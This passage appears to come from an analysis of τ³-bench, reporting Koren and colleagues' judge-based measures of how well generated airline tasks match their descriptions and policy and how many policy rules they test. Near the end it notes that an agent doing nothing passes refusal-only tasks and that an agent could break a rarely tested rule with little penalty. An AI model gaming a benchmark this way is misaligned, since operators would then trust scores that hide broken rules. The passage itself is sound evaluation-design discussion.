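The last two measures count requests that conflict with the policy because almost every task involves some rule, so counting relevant rules would make nearly any benchmark look thorough. These are the results for the 50 corrected airline tasks in τ³-bench:

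| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the description | 3.50 | 4.54 |
| Match with the policy | 5.28 | 3.80 |
| Violations per task | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Violation coverage | 31% | 46% |

The two match scores are low for tasks that had already been corrected several times, but they are weak evidence that faults remain. Koren and colleagues warn that the answer keys in τ³-bench are brief. A key may specify only whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the judge deducts points because the key omits steps such as asking for confirmation. The better tasks generated by IntellAgent include these steps. The judges also disagree about which of the two scores is lower.

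To validate the measures, Koren and colleagues deliberately damaged generated benchmarks. Scores fell steadily as they swapped expected behaviours between more tasks, and fell sharply when they paired airline tasks with the retail policy. They also compared the judges with one human annotator on 50 tasks and found the moderate to fairly strong correlations described earlier. Models ranging from GPT-5.4 to a one-billion-parameter Llama model generated all 50 tasks, so the comparison included none of the hand-written airline tasks. Some of the agreement may also come simply from recognising the weakest model's tasks.

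Low violation coverage is the more important result. Koren and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the rules is not challenged by any task. But they count a rule as covered only if at least three tasks test it, so some of these rules may be tested by one or two tasks. This threshold favours large benchmarks. Fifty tasks averaging 0.38 violations contain 19 violations, enough to cover at most six rules. The generated airline benchmarks had 100 tasks each, and the best generated tasks averaged 1.5 to 2.3 violations. Still, if only one or two of fifty tasks test a rule, an agent could break it every time and lose no more than four points. An operator that cares about a particular rule needs to write its own tests for it.

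Adding more forbidden requests would raise coverage, but an agent that does nothing passes any task that only requires a refusal. Designers can avoid this by combining a forbidden request with a permitted one. In the τ-bench task about the flight to San Francisco, the agent must refuse to change the ticket, then cancel it and book another, so an agent that does nothing fails.
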